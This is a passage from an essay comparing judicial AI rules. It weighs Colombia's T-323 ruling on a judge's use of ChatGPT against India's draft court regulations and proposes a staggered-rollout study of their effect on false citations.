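Colombia's Constitutional Court has taken a different approach to judges who use AI. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena ruled that a health insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment and transport without charging the usual fees, and included answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before using ChatGPT. It also said that judges should be open about using AI and verify its output, and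 it ordered the body that administers the courts to issue guidelines.

The Cartagena judgment did not rely on an invented precedent, so India's rule would not have voided it either. But Colombia's court looks at what part the software played in the decision, while India's looks at whether false material entered the process at all. If the judge had pasted in an invented case after finishing the reasoning, the Colombian approach suggests that the child could have kept the treatment, but a strict reading of the Indian rule would have sent the family back to court. The Colombian test is better for urgent cases like this one, though it relies on the judge's own account of when they used the software.

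The speed of appeals matters as much as the legal tradition. If a higher court can correct the order within weeks, a strict rule does the parties little harm and teaches judges to check. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the correction took almost two years. A country with quick appeals could adopt India's rule as it stands, but one with slow appeals should let the higher court decide the case itself.

### The case for India as a model

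India's draft is more useful to Kenya, Bangladesh and Nigeria than the European or English texts are. These countries also inherited the common law, and many of their judges have heavy caseloads and little research help. The AI Act relies on regulators who can supervise software makers. The English guidance is meant for judges with a secure computer and time to think, while India's draft was written for judges who lack both.

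Some of its provisions address practical problems that short guidance tends to omit. Regulation 42 requires every High Court to have a plan for working manually when an AI tool fails, and to test it periodically. This is very important where the power or internet goes down every week. Regulation 39 requires High Courts to share what they learn from AI errors, which would be valuable even between countries that use the same supplier. Neither provision requires much money or a particular kind of constitution.

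A binding text can also help a junior judge resist pressure. If a registrar presses a district judge to accept a risk score or an unreviewed AI order, the judge can cite an absolute prohibition. General advice to be careful would give the judge little support.

UNESCO's guidelines are the obvious alternative for these countries, since UNESCO wrote them for judiciaries everywhere and addresses both courts and individual judges. They are a good starting point for principles. But chief justices deciding who should approve a tool, who should record its errors and what the contract should say will find more to borrow in India's draft, even if they reject parts of it.

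### The case against copying an untested draft

India's rules have not yet governed a single case, so any country that copies them now would be copying a plan.

It is also an expensive plan. The draft creates an Apex Body with five committees, a research centre, and an AI Committee and AI Secretariat for the Supreme Court and each of the 25 High Courts. That makes:

1 + 5 + 1 + 26 + 26 = 59 bodies

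This does not include the authorities that would verify AI-generated content. The draft does not estimate their cost or identify where their experts would come from. A country with one high court could do the same work with a single committee and a technical office, which it should probably share with neighbouring countries.

The draft also doesn't define success. Mishra and colleagues object that it has no statement of purpose, so it is unclear whether it aims to reduce the backlog, widen access to justice or simply introduce AI. They add that it never defines "high-risk", although several duties depend on that term. By contrast, a court can check whether its tool is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, even if that list may be wrong about transcription.

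Other legal systems also lack results. Europe's duties for court tools have not started, and English judges have had three versions of their guidance since December 2023, but no one has published a test of whether it reduces errors. Brazil's resolution has been in force since July 2025, so it may produce the first useful figures. Until there is evidence, one advantage of England's approach is that its senior judges can replace a short guidance note within months, whereas India would have to persuade up to 26 Chief Justices to make matching changes.

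India could turn its uneven start into evidence. If some High Courts adopt the rules a year before others, researchers could compare how the two groups change:

effect of the rules = change in early courts − change in late courts

Suppose 2% of orders in both groups contain a false citation before any court adopts the rules. A year later the figure is 0.8% in the early courts and 1.5% in the late ones, which have improved because of the July ruling and better software. The rules would then account for a fall of 0.7 percentage points, not the full 1.2. Researchers would need to check roughly 10,000 orders from each group each year to measure a difference that small reliably. An automatic citation check could do most of the checking.

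Comparing High Courts that adopt the rules early with those that adopt them later would mislead if the most careful courts volunteered first. A High Court could avoid this by using regulation 56 to phase in the registers, impact assessments and disclosure duties district by district, in an order chosen by lottery. Within two years it would know whether these requirements reduce errors and how much of its judges' time they take. A chief justice in Nairobi or Dhaka could then use the results to decide what to copy.
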